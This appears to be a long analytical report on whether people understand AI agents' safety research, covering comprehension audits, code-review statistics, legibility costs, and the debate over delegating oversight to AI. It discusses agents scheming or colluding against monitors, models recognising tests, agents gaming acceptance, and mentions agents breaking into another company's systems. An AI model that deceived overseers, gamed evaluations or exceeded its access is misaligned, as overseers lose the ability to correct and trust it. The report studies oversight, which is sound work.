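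People are worse at noticing how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three with access to Google's Gemini and three without. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower presses indicate that reading the code is taking more mental effort.

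The students' reaction times were 11.2% slower with AI, but they did not rate the work as significantly more demanding. Their reaction times were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use the AI. Their comprehension scores did not improve, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

White and colleagues suspect that the students had built a weaker mental picture of the code with AI and had to work harder to answer questions about it. About a quarter of the students said they had largely read the AI's explanations instead of the code, which would fit this explanation. But White and colleagues acknowledge that extra effort can also be a sign of deeper engagement. The quiz was too easy to settle the matter, with perfect scores on about half of the tasks. The study therefore shows only that AI did not help with easy code and took effort that the students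 did not notice, not that it is useless for understanding difficult code.

Better design can make AI more useful for learning. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a purpose-built teaching system learned more than people who used a plain assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Their advantage over people who used an AI set up as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, and could be due to chance. Both figures are for learning measured immediately afterwards.

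A laboratory cannot tell from ordinary records of AI use whether its researchers are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI, but that their ability to work without it does not improve or even declines. Companies' usage data show people applying skills they already have, but seldom show whether they are gaining new ones. A safety team could therefore produce more research every month, and have excellent productivity figures, while its members became less able to judge that research.

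### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn things from an AI that no person knew before. The program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people might not know.

Researchers searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that represent concepts. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. For each concept, they then collected chess positions in which it determined AlphaZero's choice of move.

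Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. They did better on the new positions than they had at the start. They could not have succeeded by memorising moves, because they had not seen the new positions before.

All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves, so the study cannot show how much of their improvement came from those moves and how much came from practice. The researchers had also selected concepts that were easy enough for another AI to learn, so the result does not show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts. Still, it is good evidence that human experts can learn some knowledge from a superhuman system, and that they can learn it from examples without a written explanation.

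Safety researchers could try the same method. A reader would predict how a model will behave in 20 situations, see what it did, and then predict its behaviour in 20 new ones. If her second set of predictions is better, she has learned something about the model, even if she can't yet put it into words. She would still need to explain what she learned before her colleagues could check it.

### How far the results apply to safety researchers

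The evidence about self-reports probably applies to safety researchers too, though less clearly when they read work in their own speciality.

Shen and Tamkin's result probably holds for safety researchers too, though the size of the effect may differ. Programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including those with seven or more years of coding. But participants received a flat fee for about an hour's work and had little reason to remember the library. A safety researcher who must defend a result has more reason to study it, and can spend days doing so. On the other hand, she may contribute much less to the research than those programmers did to their code, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when agents do the whole task.

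The code comprehension study is weaker evidence because its longest programs had about 70 lines and its participants were students. An agent's report might depend on thousands of lines of code, more than anyone could read in the time available. AI explanations could then be much more useful, but readers would also find it harder to notice when an explanation was wrong.

The chess study is close to a best case for this kind of test. Grandmasters have spent most of their lives studying the game, and they could assume AlphaZero's moves were good because it plays better than any human. Safety researchers have no comparable reason to trust an agent's judgement about whether a model is honest. If they learned to predict the agent's conclusions, they might only be learning its mistakes.

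All these experiments also relied on questions with known answers. On hard-to-supervise tasks, the examiners may be wrong. The tests can then show whether readers understand the research as well as the examiners do, but not whether either group is right.

Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals is closer to the situation that matters, because experienced safety researchers read AI-written work and sometimes misread it. But the study did not test whether these readers could predict the results, find planted errors or build on the ideas.

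A direct experiment would randomly assign safety researchers to read an agent's full report, the same report without its explanation, or only the abstract. Half of the reports would contain a planted flaw. Working without AI, the researchers would then decide whether to accept the report and predict the result of a changed experiment. A month later, they would answer new questions. If those who read the full report predicted no better than those who read the abstract, the report would not have given them the understanding that the legibility requirement was meant to ensure.

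To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, such an experiment would need about 30 people in each group, or 90 in all. Few laboratories could spare that many safety researchers. The experiment would need fewer people if each person read several reports, some with explanations and some without, as the students in White and colleagues' study did with pieces of code. Several laboratories could also pool their results, provided they used the same reports and agreed on the marking beforehand.

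## Auditing the people responsible for the research

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to check whether the people who approved a particular result understood it. Independent auditors would question the team that accepted the work. Experiments with planted flaws cannot check this, because they show only whether safety researchers generally learn anything from agents' reports.

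### How an audit works

The auditors examine one *contribution* at a time. A contribution is a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the agents and accepted their results is accountable for all of it.

The process has six stages:

1. *Onboarding.* Auditors with the skills of subject experts learn the company's systems and methods, much as new employees would.
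2. *Monitoring.* They follow code changes, experiments, computing budgets and planned releases, and look for signs that people are paying less attention to agents' work.
3. *Selection.* Within a fixed budget, they choose some contributions because they look risky and others at random.
4. *Audit.* They study the contribution, question the team and grade its understanding.
5. *Response.* The team can request corrections or appeal to a review board, and the company has to repair any gaps.
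6. *Strategic updates.* The auditors and the review board look for trends, compare how strictly different auditors grade, and revise the rubric.

The team learns of the audit only shortly before the meeting, after the auditors have prepared. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can insist on anyone who had a material role. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. They must disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold as if it had failed.

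A fictional case shows why the auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team has built a program, mostly with coding agents, that trains a model in many ways and automatically passes the best-scoring version to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the lead replies that the program excludes that run. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A failed run could therefore win partly on tests it never took, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every change to the code and it had passed all its automatic tests. Bodkin and colleagues had Claude draft this case and then edited it, so the case illustrates the method but is not evidence that the method works.

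### What the team has to know

The required depth depends on the aspect of the work. The questions in this table apply the three tiers to the invented honesty report.

| Required depth | Aspects of the work | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, research process | What does the grading program do with an answer it can't classify? |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | How did the agent arrive at a lie rate of 3%? |
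| Limited | Model internals, root causes of the model's behaviour | Why did the model lie in those 24 conversations? |

Each top-tier question needs an adequate answer from at least one person. For each middle-tier question, someone has to show that they gave the matter due consideration. The team can pass even if no one can answer the last question.

The audit has three grades. A *pass* may come with optional advice. A *conditional pass* means that the team has a gap in a less important area, or lost knowledge when a colleague left, and must repair the gap by a deadline. A *failure* means that the team has at least one critical gap in its understanding.

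After a failure, the company has to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team understands the work, and an appeal does not suspend it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the releases that the unit's failed work affected.

### How many audits it takes

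Suppose that a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *p* is the chance of finding at least one failure, then

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ = *p*

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

A 90% chance of finding a failure when 10% of contributions would fail requires ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9, or 22 audits, which matches Bodkin and colleagues' figure. They also give the other numbers in the table, except the row for a 1% failure rate, which follows from the same formula.

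| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The method is well suited to detecting the danger that worries Bodkin and colleagues most, a general loss of understanding across a company. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits are almost certain to reveal the problem. But if only 1% would fail, 22 audits have a 20% chance of finding a failure, and reaching a 90% chance would take more than two years at two audits a week. Bodkin and colleagues accept that when failures are rare, auditors have to rely on warning signs to decide where to look.

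The formula assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent. Suppose they audit two contributions from each of 11 teams, and any team that fails one audit would also fail the other. The second audit of each team then adds nothing, and with a 10% failure rate, the chance of finding a failure drops from 90% to 69%.

It also assumes that auditors never grade wrongly. If they notice a lack of understanding only half the time, they need 45 audits instead of 22. And if auditors wrongly fail 5% of the teams that understand their work, 22 audits of a company with no problem have a 68% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure should therefore prompt a closer look, but it does not show that understanding is collapsing.

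### Whether people are reviewing code less closely

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for evidence that human attention is already declining. Laboratories' own code is private, so they studied 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Contributors propose changes to the code, which colleagues can review and comment on before accepting. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. From April to June 2026, the projects accepted about 162,000 changes.

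By then, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many AI tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

People other than the author consistently reviewed close to 80% of changes without detected AI use. The share was usually several percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes.

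However, reviewers were writing far fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.44 on AI-assisted changes (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.82 on other changes (46%).

Most of this fall came from changes getting longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 770 with AI and 600 without. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, and were almost the same for both groups.

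Comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer may read 600 lines carefully and find nothing to criticise, or may object to a variable's name without understanding the program. People might also comment less because the code has improved or because an AI reviewer has already caught the obvious problems. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention, and acknowledge that public projects differ from laboratories' internal research. The study does not show how much laboratories' own reviewers understand, but it gives laboratories a reason to measure it.

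### What a pilot would cost and whether anyone has run one

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits that would not require the laboratory to pause anything. Two full-time outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning the company's systems and then conduct about two audits a week. If four employees attend each 90-minute meeting, the meetings take 132 hours of staff time. With time for reading reports, the estimate is about 150 staff hours and 1,000 auditor hours. This excludes onboarding, setting up access, and any extra time people spend understanding their work because they expect an audit.

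The two auditors would grade each case separately before discussing it, with a target of at least 90% agreement. The pilot would also test whether signs such as falling review rates predict gaps in understanding.

If the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the team understood its work or the audit had failed to detect its ignorance, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. A laboratory could partly solve this by adding a few control audits, in which researchers who had read only a summary of a contribution would pose as the team responsible for it. If the auditors passed them, a pass by the real team would be little evidence that it understood its work.

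No laboratory appears to have run such a pilot. In the closest programme, which OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, staff from four outside organisations will work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these descriptions mentions testing whether employees understand their work.

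The labour required does not seem to be the main obstacle, because Apollo alone will send six people for four months, four times the labour a comprehension pilot would need from its auditors. The terms of access are a bigger problem. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, believes only two of the four organisations can talk to employees at all, and says none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

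Apollo's terms for publishing its findings would suit a comprehension audit even less. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a rule that Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This may work for a study of models, which Apollo can test itself. In a comprehension audit, employees' statements are the main evidence, so the company could prevent the auditors from publishing the basis for a failing grade.

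### What a pass leaves open

In another of the fictional cases, a team passes even though its research is wrong. A benchmark score changes by six points for no obvious reason. The engineer repeats the test with a new random seed on a different machine, gets a normal score and reports only that one. When an auditor asks why, the engineer cannot justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes because it noticed the problem, considered several causes and recorded its decision to move on.

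Bodkin and colleagues defend this outcome by arguing that errors of judgement occur in every research programme. If auditors failed teams for these errors, the grades would no longer show whether people were losing their understanding, and teams would have a reason to hide mistakes. That is a good argument for grading judgement and understanding separately. But this case is borderline, because someone who cannot see why a second run fails to explain the first has missed an error in the analysis, and finding errors is part of understanding. Two competent auditors could easily grade it differently. Whatever the grade, a company should not present a pass as evidence for the result, and should have other experts review the result separately.

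The exemption for root causes is a more serious weakness in safety research than in capabilities research. A company can use a faster training method without knowing why it works. But if a model lied in 3% of test conversations, whether it will be honest in use depends on why it was honest in the other 97%. It may have learned to be honest, or it may have recognised the test. A team that doesn't know which is true could still pass the audit.

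Nobody can yet fully explain why advanced models behave as they do, so it would be unreasonable for auditors to demand this of contributors. Every team would fail, and the grades would be useless. Auditors could instead ask the team to name the explanations it has not ruled out and to say what each would imply for the release. For the honesty test, a good answer would be that the result means little if the model recognised the test, and that the team could check by making the conversations more realistic. For safety research, the findings and their analysis should also move up to the deep tier, because the people deciding on a release rely on them.

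### Cramming, scapegoating and conflicts of interest

A team might learn just enough to pass after it hears about the audit. Short notice and follow-up questions that the team cannot rehearse are meant to prevent this. Auditors also look for notes and other records showing that people understood the work when they approved it. If a team manages to learn everything in three days, that knowledge is still useful, but the team lacked it when it approved the work. Auditors may also wrongly conclude that a researcher never understood a change if she understood it in March, forgot the details by June, and kept no notes.

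A company could also use audits to blame its researchers for systems that no one could have understood. The proposal makes the whole team responsible, forbids letting a failure affect anyone's performance review, and does not require anyone to explain what the field as a whole cannot. These rules would help, but colleagues would still know whose audit delayed a release. Bodkin and colleagues also hope that the prospect of an audit will make people work harder to understand what they approve, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated systems more carefully. This incentive probably depends partly on failure being unpleasant, so removing all the discomfort may also remove some of the benefit.

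Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest making external audits mandatory, not letting companies choose their auditors, rotating auditors regularly, and having an accrediting body oversee their work. They concede that few organisations have the expertise, that those organisations have only a handful of possible clients, and that companies grant most of the access voluntarily. Current practice is far from this proposal. Anthropic has chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

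Even independent auditors may not be able to keep up with the work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. In the comprehension audit, auditors could use AI to find and learn about the relevant material, but they would have to understand enough to question the team themselves. This seems feasible for one experiment in the roughly 45 hours allotted to each audit, but less so for a contribution consisting of hundreds of agent runs.

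### How nuclear operators prove their understanding

Nuclear reactor operators have to pass regular examinations of their understanding, partly because of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators there misread what was happening in the reactor, and it was damaged beyond repair by the time anyone recognised the problem. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, quotes the presidential commission's finding that "the depth of understanding, even of senior reactor operators, left them unprepared".

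Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear reactor operator's licence covers only one facility and expires after six years. Operators must pass a practical test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. If they fail, the regulator can order them to complete more training before returning to duty. Operators must also work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep their licence active, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming their normal duties.

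These rules treat understanding as something people can lose, but a comprehension audit normally examines each contribution only once. A laboratory could repeat the audit for any result it still relies on a year later. It could also publish its grading standards, as the NRC does in *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*.

The regulator's experience is also a warning about letting companies examine their own staff. Until 1994, licensed operators had to pass further examinations that the regulator conducted. It then dropped the requirement and began inspecting the plants' own programmes. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* describes deficiencies and weaknesses that inspectors found in those programmes. Bodkin and colleagues would allow laboratories to run comprehension audits internally, so an outside body should at least repeat a sample of them.

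The comparison has limits, because engineers understand the physics of a reactor well and examiners know the right answer to most of their questions. A plant also changes slowly, while an AI company may replace its training methods several times a year. But operators practise on simulators, where an instructor can stage a loss of coolant and watch how they respond. Auditors could similarly plant an error in a copy of the team's own experiment.

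## Weighing the costs and handling results that nobody can follow

Two full-time auditors would examine about two contributions a week. Someone still has to decide whether to accept everything else the agents produce, and the time this takes is the most visible drawback of a legibility requirement. Delays, abandoned methods and a drift towards easy questions are harder to see and may do more harm.

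### The reading load

In the example laboratory, agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, and each task would take a person four hours. The table shows how many people, working eight hours a day, the laboratory would need under different reading plans.

| Reading plan | Tasks read each day | People needed | Tasks nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours on every task | 10,000 | 5,000 | None |
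| Six minutes on every task | 10,000 | 125 | None |
| Four hours on a random 1% | 100 | 50 | 99% |
| One hour on each of the 200 tasks that matter most to the next release | 200 | 25 | 98% |

Spending four hours reviewing every task would cancel most of the benefit of using agents. Six minutes per task would still allow some review of each one, but that is a fortieth of the time a person would have needed to do the work. In six minutes, a reader can confirm that a report lists its assumptions and links to its logs, but she cannot follow many of the links. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers had perhaps ten minutes for each safety proposal and at first agreed hardly more often than chance.

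Reading a random 1% of the results would reveal widespread carelessness, as with the steps of a safety case, but any particular faulty result would have a 99% chance of going unread. A sample of 100 is nearly as informative about 100,000 tasks as about 10,000, so the laboratory would not have to hire more readers as its agents sped up. The six-minute plan would need 1,250 people for 100,000 tasks.

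Reading the 200 most important tasks is probably the best use of the first 25 readers a laboratory can spare, provided that someone who understands the release decision chooses the tasks. Adding the random sample brings the total to 75 readers, which is still a lot of scarce expertise, and nearly all of the work remains unread.

### Delay

Suppose an agent has to run 30 one-hour experiments, each building on the one before. Without interruptions, it finishes in 30 hours. If a person has to approve each experiment before the next can start, and each approval takes one working day, the project takes six weeks.

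Carlsmith describes a way to avoid most of this delay. The agents keep working while people evaluate the results as they appear and intervene only if they find a problem. If the fifth experiment is flawed, the team may have to throw away the 25 that followed, but losing about a day of computing is usually much better than a six-week delay. So approval should normally come before anyone relies on a result, not before each step. The exceptions are steps that could themselves do harm, such as giving an untested model internet access.

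Approval at the end still creates a queue if reviewers are slower than agents. A team that can check 5,000 of the 10,000 daily tasks falls behind by 5,000 every day. After 20 working days, 100,000 tasks are waiting, and a new one will wait another 20 days. The laboratory can then slow its agents, exempt some of the work from review, or review everything faster, which is the only option that doesn't have to be announced.

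### Methods and questions that people give up

A legibility requirement can exclude useful methods as well as slow them down. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although researchers do not fully understand how it works. A regulator that insisted on a full explanation would have kept it from them. A safety team could similarly lose a good training method that succeeds on every hidden benchmark but that nobody can explain.

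Rules about how agents must work can also hinder research. In its April study, Anthropic found that requiring agents to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write the code badly hurt their progress. Agents that were free to choose started with experiments that needed few resources and committed to more demanding ones later. A requirement should therefore specify what the agent hands over and leave the order of work to the agent, except that the agent must record its analysis plan before it sees the results.

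Legibility requirements favour questions that are easy to review, and this is probably their hardest drawback to notice. Suppose reviewers need two days to accept a new benchmark result, but 20 days to accept an argument about whether any benchmark can predict a model's honesty on long tasks. In 40 days they can accept 20 benchmark results or two such arguments. A manager who counts accepted results will prefer the 20, and agents whose training rewards acceptance will learn to propose that kind of work. The laboratory can counter this by reserving a fixed share of its reviewers' time, perhaps a third, for important questions that are slow to review.

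*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) makes a related argument, calling a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow a system's release while such a problem is plainly unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve obscure problems they do not know about. Dai concludes that work on legible problems could have little value or even do harm, and that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it.

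One commenter doubted that leaders hold back even when problems are obvious. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Dai also discusses a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve the more legible problems first to learn how to solve the others. These are good reasons to doubt that solving a legible problem does harm. But even if it does no harm, a laboratory that solves only the problems its leaders understand will leave the others open. The laboratory could accept a clear description of an unsolved problem as finished research, so that agents and their supervisors get credit for finding one.

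### Compliance in form only

A laboratory with a growing queue of reports to review may meet its legibility requirement without anyone understanding the work, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the rule requires a list of assumptions and a person's approval. The agent's well-written report on the honesty test lists four true, harmless assumptions but omits the doubtful one, that evasive answers do not count as lies. The reviewer asks another AI whether the report meets the requirement, gets a yes and approves it in 90 seconds.

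Formal certification can also leave open whether staff understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for that standard check whether a company has the right management processes, but they don't check this understanding.

A laboratory can look for several signs that its reviews have become empty:

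- Reviewers take about as long to approve a difficult result as an easy one.
- They hardly ever reject anything, although planted errors get through.
- Their comments concern wording and layout, and nobody asks for another experiment.
- The explanations are interchangeable. If someone removes the numbers and names from ten of them, a colleague cannot match them to the ten results.
- When a result later proves wrong, the laboratory learns this from an agent or a customer, and never from the person who approved it.

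Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking for similar signs in records of people's conversations with agents. The records could show how precisely people specify the work, how often they question or redirect it, and how long they spend inspecting the output. Laboratories could also check how accurate the documentation is and how much people revise it. Bodkin and colleagues have tried only one of their five kinds of measure, code review, on public projects.

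Bodkin and colleagues examined 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter, mostly with automation. In early 2024, people other than the author reviewed about half of these accounts' changes. By 2026 the share had fallen below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. People left comments within the code on 3–7% of these accounts' changes, compared with 20–26% of everyone else's. The group was defined by volume, not AI use, so review seems to decline as output rises, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

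None of these signs proves that people have stopped understanding the work, and reviewers can manipulate some of them. For example, a reviewer who knows that software is timing her can leave a report open while she does something else. A test with planted errors is harder to fake because she has to find them. If she can't, the best remedy is usually to give her less to review. Requiring reviewers to read 200 results carefully protects a laboratory better than requiring them to sign off on all 10,000.

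Some people at the laboratories are open about how far review has changed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who wrote in July 2026 that the company was "on step 3 and pushing toward 4" of a scale of AI adoption. At step 3, automatic reviews check code quality and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. A company this open about its practice at least does not lead outsiders to believe that a person has understood every change.

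### Results that resist explanation

People could follow most unread research if they had more time or if it were better written. Other results may be too hard to follow even for experts with plenty of time. Anthropic warned in April that agents' ideas could become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways people struggle to notice, which could create an "alien science". That science would include the safety arguments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which are built on concepts foreign to human thought.

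Laboratories can easily mistake work that nobody has read for work that nobody can understand. Before a laboratory decides that a result is incomprehensible, it should give two or three experts a few weeks to study it and question the agent. If they can say which step they cannot follow and why, the laboratory has at least learned what is missing.

Asimov Press compares results that nobody can follow with the moves of chess engines. Top engines often play in ways that grandmasters cannot fully explain, but players trust them because the engines are plainly stronger than any person. Human help was still useful in 2005, when two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers in a tournament, but by 2017 a human partner added nothing to AlphaZero. If safety research follows the same pattern, human reviewers may eventually make it worse.

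The comparison depends on having a score. Anyone can make two engines play 1,000 games and count the wins, and at worst a bad move loses a game. Asimov Press also points out that an engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific AI might change the concepts people use to judge its work. In safety research, agents could earn the same kind of trust for tasks with a reliable score, such as finding bugs, but not yet for judging whether a very capable model would cause a disaster, because nobody can let the model try 1,000 times and count the disasters.

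### What to do with such a result

Suppose an agent discovers a quantity, calculated from a model's internal activity, that rises when the model lies. This has held for all 12 models the team has tried. The agent also gives a 300-page argument that any model in which the quantity stays low is honest. The team's best researchers have spent a month on the argument and cannot follow it.

The laboratory could reject the result. Marro and colleagues include a useful form of rejection in their method for comparing AI models on mathematics that people cannot fully check. A critic can challenge an answer as *obscure*, meaning that a checker with a fixed budget cannot verify it because it leaves out steps, definitions or reasons. The critic has to identify the gap, so a laboratory that rejects work on this ground tells the agent what to supply, and the agent can try again. But if the laboratory simply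 throws the quantity away, it may lose a better lie detector than any it has.

The laboratory could also wait while people and other agents translate the argument. Asimov Press calls for systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, and for public stores of AI findings that people can question. It warns that without these, discoveries may go unused because nobody knows how to apply them. Translation has worked at least once, when grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero's moves. But it can take a long time and may fail, so the laboratory should set a deadline for choosing another option.

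Time spent on translation can also make later delegation safer, because researchers who learn why the quantity works will be better able to check the next thing an agent discovers. A client who cannot judge a builder's work could hire an inspector, but if she knows nothing about building, she may be unable to judge the inspector either, so at some point she has to learn some of the trade herself.

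Limited use is often better than rejecting the result or waiting, and it works best when the unexplained result can only make people more cautious. Suppose the laboratory's existing lie detector, which its researchers understand, catches 80 of 100 planted lies, and the new quantity catches 15 of the other 20. If either can raise an alarm, the laboratory catches 95. If the new quantity turns out to be worthless outside these tests, the laboratory still catches 80 and loses only the time spent on false alarms, whereas it could catch none if it had replaced the old detector.

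The laboratory should not use the quantity to clear a model for release, because that would make people less cautious based on an argument nobody can follow. It should also make sure nobody relaxes another safeguard because of the new detector.

People can check somewhat more research if other models search it for errors. In Marro and colleagues' method, an answer stands if no critic convincingly proves it wrong. Models look for the errors, and people settle only the narrow disputes on which the judging models disagree, such as whether a counterexample refutes a step. Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, and the models' ranking stayed consistent even when weaker models replaced people as judges.

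Marro and colleagues stress that an answer that survives is not necessarily correct, because a stronger critic might find an error that the others missed. The laboratory should therefore treat survival as temporary and repeat the attack whenever it has a stronger model. The method also works best where a wrong answer contains a specific error that a person can check. A bad judgement about what a test of short conversations implies for long tasks may contain no such error.

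Finally, it could rely on the agent and act on the whole argument. People disagree sharply about when that would be reasonable.

### The dispute over delegating beyond understanding

Bodkin and colleagues would stop work on a contribution until the people responsible understand it, and would keep people in charge of oversight until there is a strong safety case for doing without them. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They see no reason to accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding, since nobody has proved that AI review is adequate.

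This position assumes that people can still understand the important parts of the work if they take the time, and that doing so helps them catch dangerous mistakes. It also assumes that when a company stops, the result is not simply that a less careful one gets ahead. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this last problem and think the best answer would be rules that bind every laboratory.

The strongest objection to requiring human oversight is that it isn't necessarily safer. Human overseers can leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with a misaligned agent or simply make mistakes. If agents became better and more reliable overseers than people, requiring human overseers would add risk.

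The 2025 plan for passing the buck to AI builds on that reply. It treats handing over a task as the safer choice when the agents meet two conditions:

- *Capability.* The agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires.
- *Trust.* The agents are about as safe as they appear to be, and will remain at least as safe as those people until the task is finished.

A developer could test capability by working with the agents for months and by giving them research problems with known answers. For example, it could leave all AI safety research from 2024 out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the main results. Trust is harder to establish. The plan offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

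1. The agents are not hiding bad intentions, and they will keep testing one another for signs of change.
2. Even if some agents did turn bad, they could do harm only by coordinating with several others that are watching them, which is difficult.
3. Agents have already done so much research under human supervision on whether to hand over the task that more supervised research would hardly change the answer.
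4. The agents have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for reporting one another.

The first two arguments depend on the agents not all failing together. If they are copies of one model, a single persuasive idea could change the behaviour of all of them, whereas a human overseer might notice it and object. The first argument also requires the developer either to test the agents on work similar to the task or to trust them to extend the tests as the work becomes harder.

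Critics compare the plan to hiring someone for a job you do not know how to do. The reply is that by then the agents would have proved researchers wrong so often that the researchers trusted the agents' judgement more than their own. But agents can prove people wrong only on questions whose answers eventually become known, and whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions may not be one of them. The standard is also only comparative, so agents could meet it by being safer than human overseers even if both were likely to fail.

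Some evidence suggests that current models do not yet meet the capability condition. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched experienced researchers' preferences between safety proposals less often than other researchers did. It scored 60% overall but 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, but a developer that wanted to let models choose which safety research to do would need better evidence than this.

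Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot check a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how carefully they work. If an agent produced the output, evidence about the process includes how the agent behaves on tasks that people can check and what its internal activity reveals about its aims. This evidence matters more when the output is harder to judge. Carlsmith does not think people need to understand everything that goes into a safe superintelligence, because people may not be the ones who build it.

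A laboratory that relies on evidence about the process has to assume that good work on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check. Carlsmith would first have agents run huge numbers of experiments on when good behaviour carries over and how to read a model's internal activity. A scheming agent could distort this evidence. If that happened, people would have to rely mostly on checking outputs, and Carlsmith would prefer to look for a different plan.

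Bowkis and colleagues see a gap in this approach even when no agent is scheming. Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests miss evasive answers, the agent can become excellent at predicting their results without learning anything about evasion. To find out whether its skill carries over to designing tests, people have to judge the tests it designs, which they could not do to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that choosing judges carefully, improving interfaces or structuring discussion will make human judgement good enough for the hardest tasks. They hope for new ways to divide those tasks into parts that people can judge, or for a theory that reliably predicts what carries over.

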